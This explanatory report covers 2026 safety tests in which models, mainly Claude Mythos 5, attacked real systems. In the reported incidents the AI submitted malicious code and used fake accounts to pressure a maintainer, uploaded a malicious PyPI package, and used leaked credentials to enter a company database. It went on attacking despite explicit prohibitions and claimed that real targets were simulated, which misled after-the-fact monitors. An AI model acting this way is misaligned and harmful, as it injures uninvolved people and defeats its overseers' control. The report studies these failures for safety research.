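In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve secret data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious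 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure to what extent the model had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

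Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). Agents on long tasks often replace their full history with a summary to save space. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A program without internet access simulated the results of the model's actions.

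With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fake, this information should have reduced the number of attacks. That belief may still have played a role, because the model may have interpreted the same summary differently while working on the task. It often justified its attacks by claiming that the targets were simulated, sometimes for poor reasons. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Still, better information is not enough to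 make an agent safe if it can state the facts correctly and attack anyway.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines other exercises in which models broke into real systems. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public source of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

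The researchers replayed parts of three incidents with altered information. The table shows what changed.

| Model | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Wrote that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but took actions outside the exercise about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was real | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
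| Internal research model | A sentence in its reasoning stating that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice prohibiting access | Acted against the company in 23% of replays, mostly only reading data |

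The internal research model's behaviour depended heavily on whether its reasoning described the target as real. Opus 4.7 recognized from the start that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack, so correcting a mistaken belief about whether the target was real would not have stopped it.

A plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package, but AISI's additions did not reduce the model's attacks. Placement may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic put the statement in the latest output the model received, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. The reminder was still correct, but the model's own recent actions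 seem to have weakened its effect.

### How far old training data explain the attacks

Some of the models' reasoning did involve the date. The internal research model considered whether the June 2026 date was fake and whether it was working in a sealed, future-dated replica of the world. Mythos 5 gave only a 5 percent chance that its target was real, citing what it took to be a simulated clock as one reason.

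Old training data cannot be the main reason Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation. Anthropic showed the outputs from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without their context, to separate copies of the model with the same training data. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1 percent of its actions. The difference must come from the context, which included the false statement about internet access and a growing record of the model's own plan.

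Mythos 5 had correctly recognized that the practice network was simulated, but it kept applying this conclusion after it reached the real internet, where it no longer held. This failure to update does not fully explain the model's behavior. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of its answers to researchers' questions, but by action 250 it did so in only about 15 percent. A model that had failed to notice where it was would be unlikely to acknowledge the danger first and deny it later. Anthropic concludes that a tendency to continue with a chosen plan biased how the model interpreted the evidence.

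Models' mistaken claims that they are in a simulation can also weaken oversight. Anthropic found that a monitor reading models' reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

AISI's experiments also suggest that suspecting a test can make models safer or less safe, depending on what they believe about the test. Of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked after receiving information that led them to say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects its limits. Such suspicion generally led models not to attack,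 whereas thinking that the targets were fake gave them a reason to continue.

Safety tests are hard to interpret when a model believes it is in a simulation. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two earlier models. But Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. GPT-6 Astra might behave better towards real people, but Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real. The researchers therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that it is in one.

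In two of Anthropic's incidents, harm followed a change that the model had noticed. The internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the quit command did not work. By the time it had tried and failed to quit seven more times during the run, it had broken into another organisation's system. When researchers replayed the internal research model's case with a way to quit without penalty, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.
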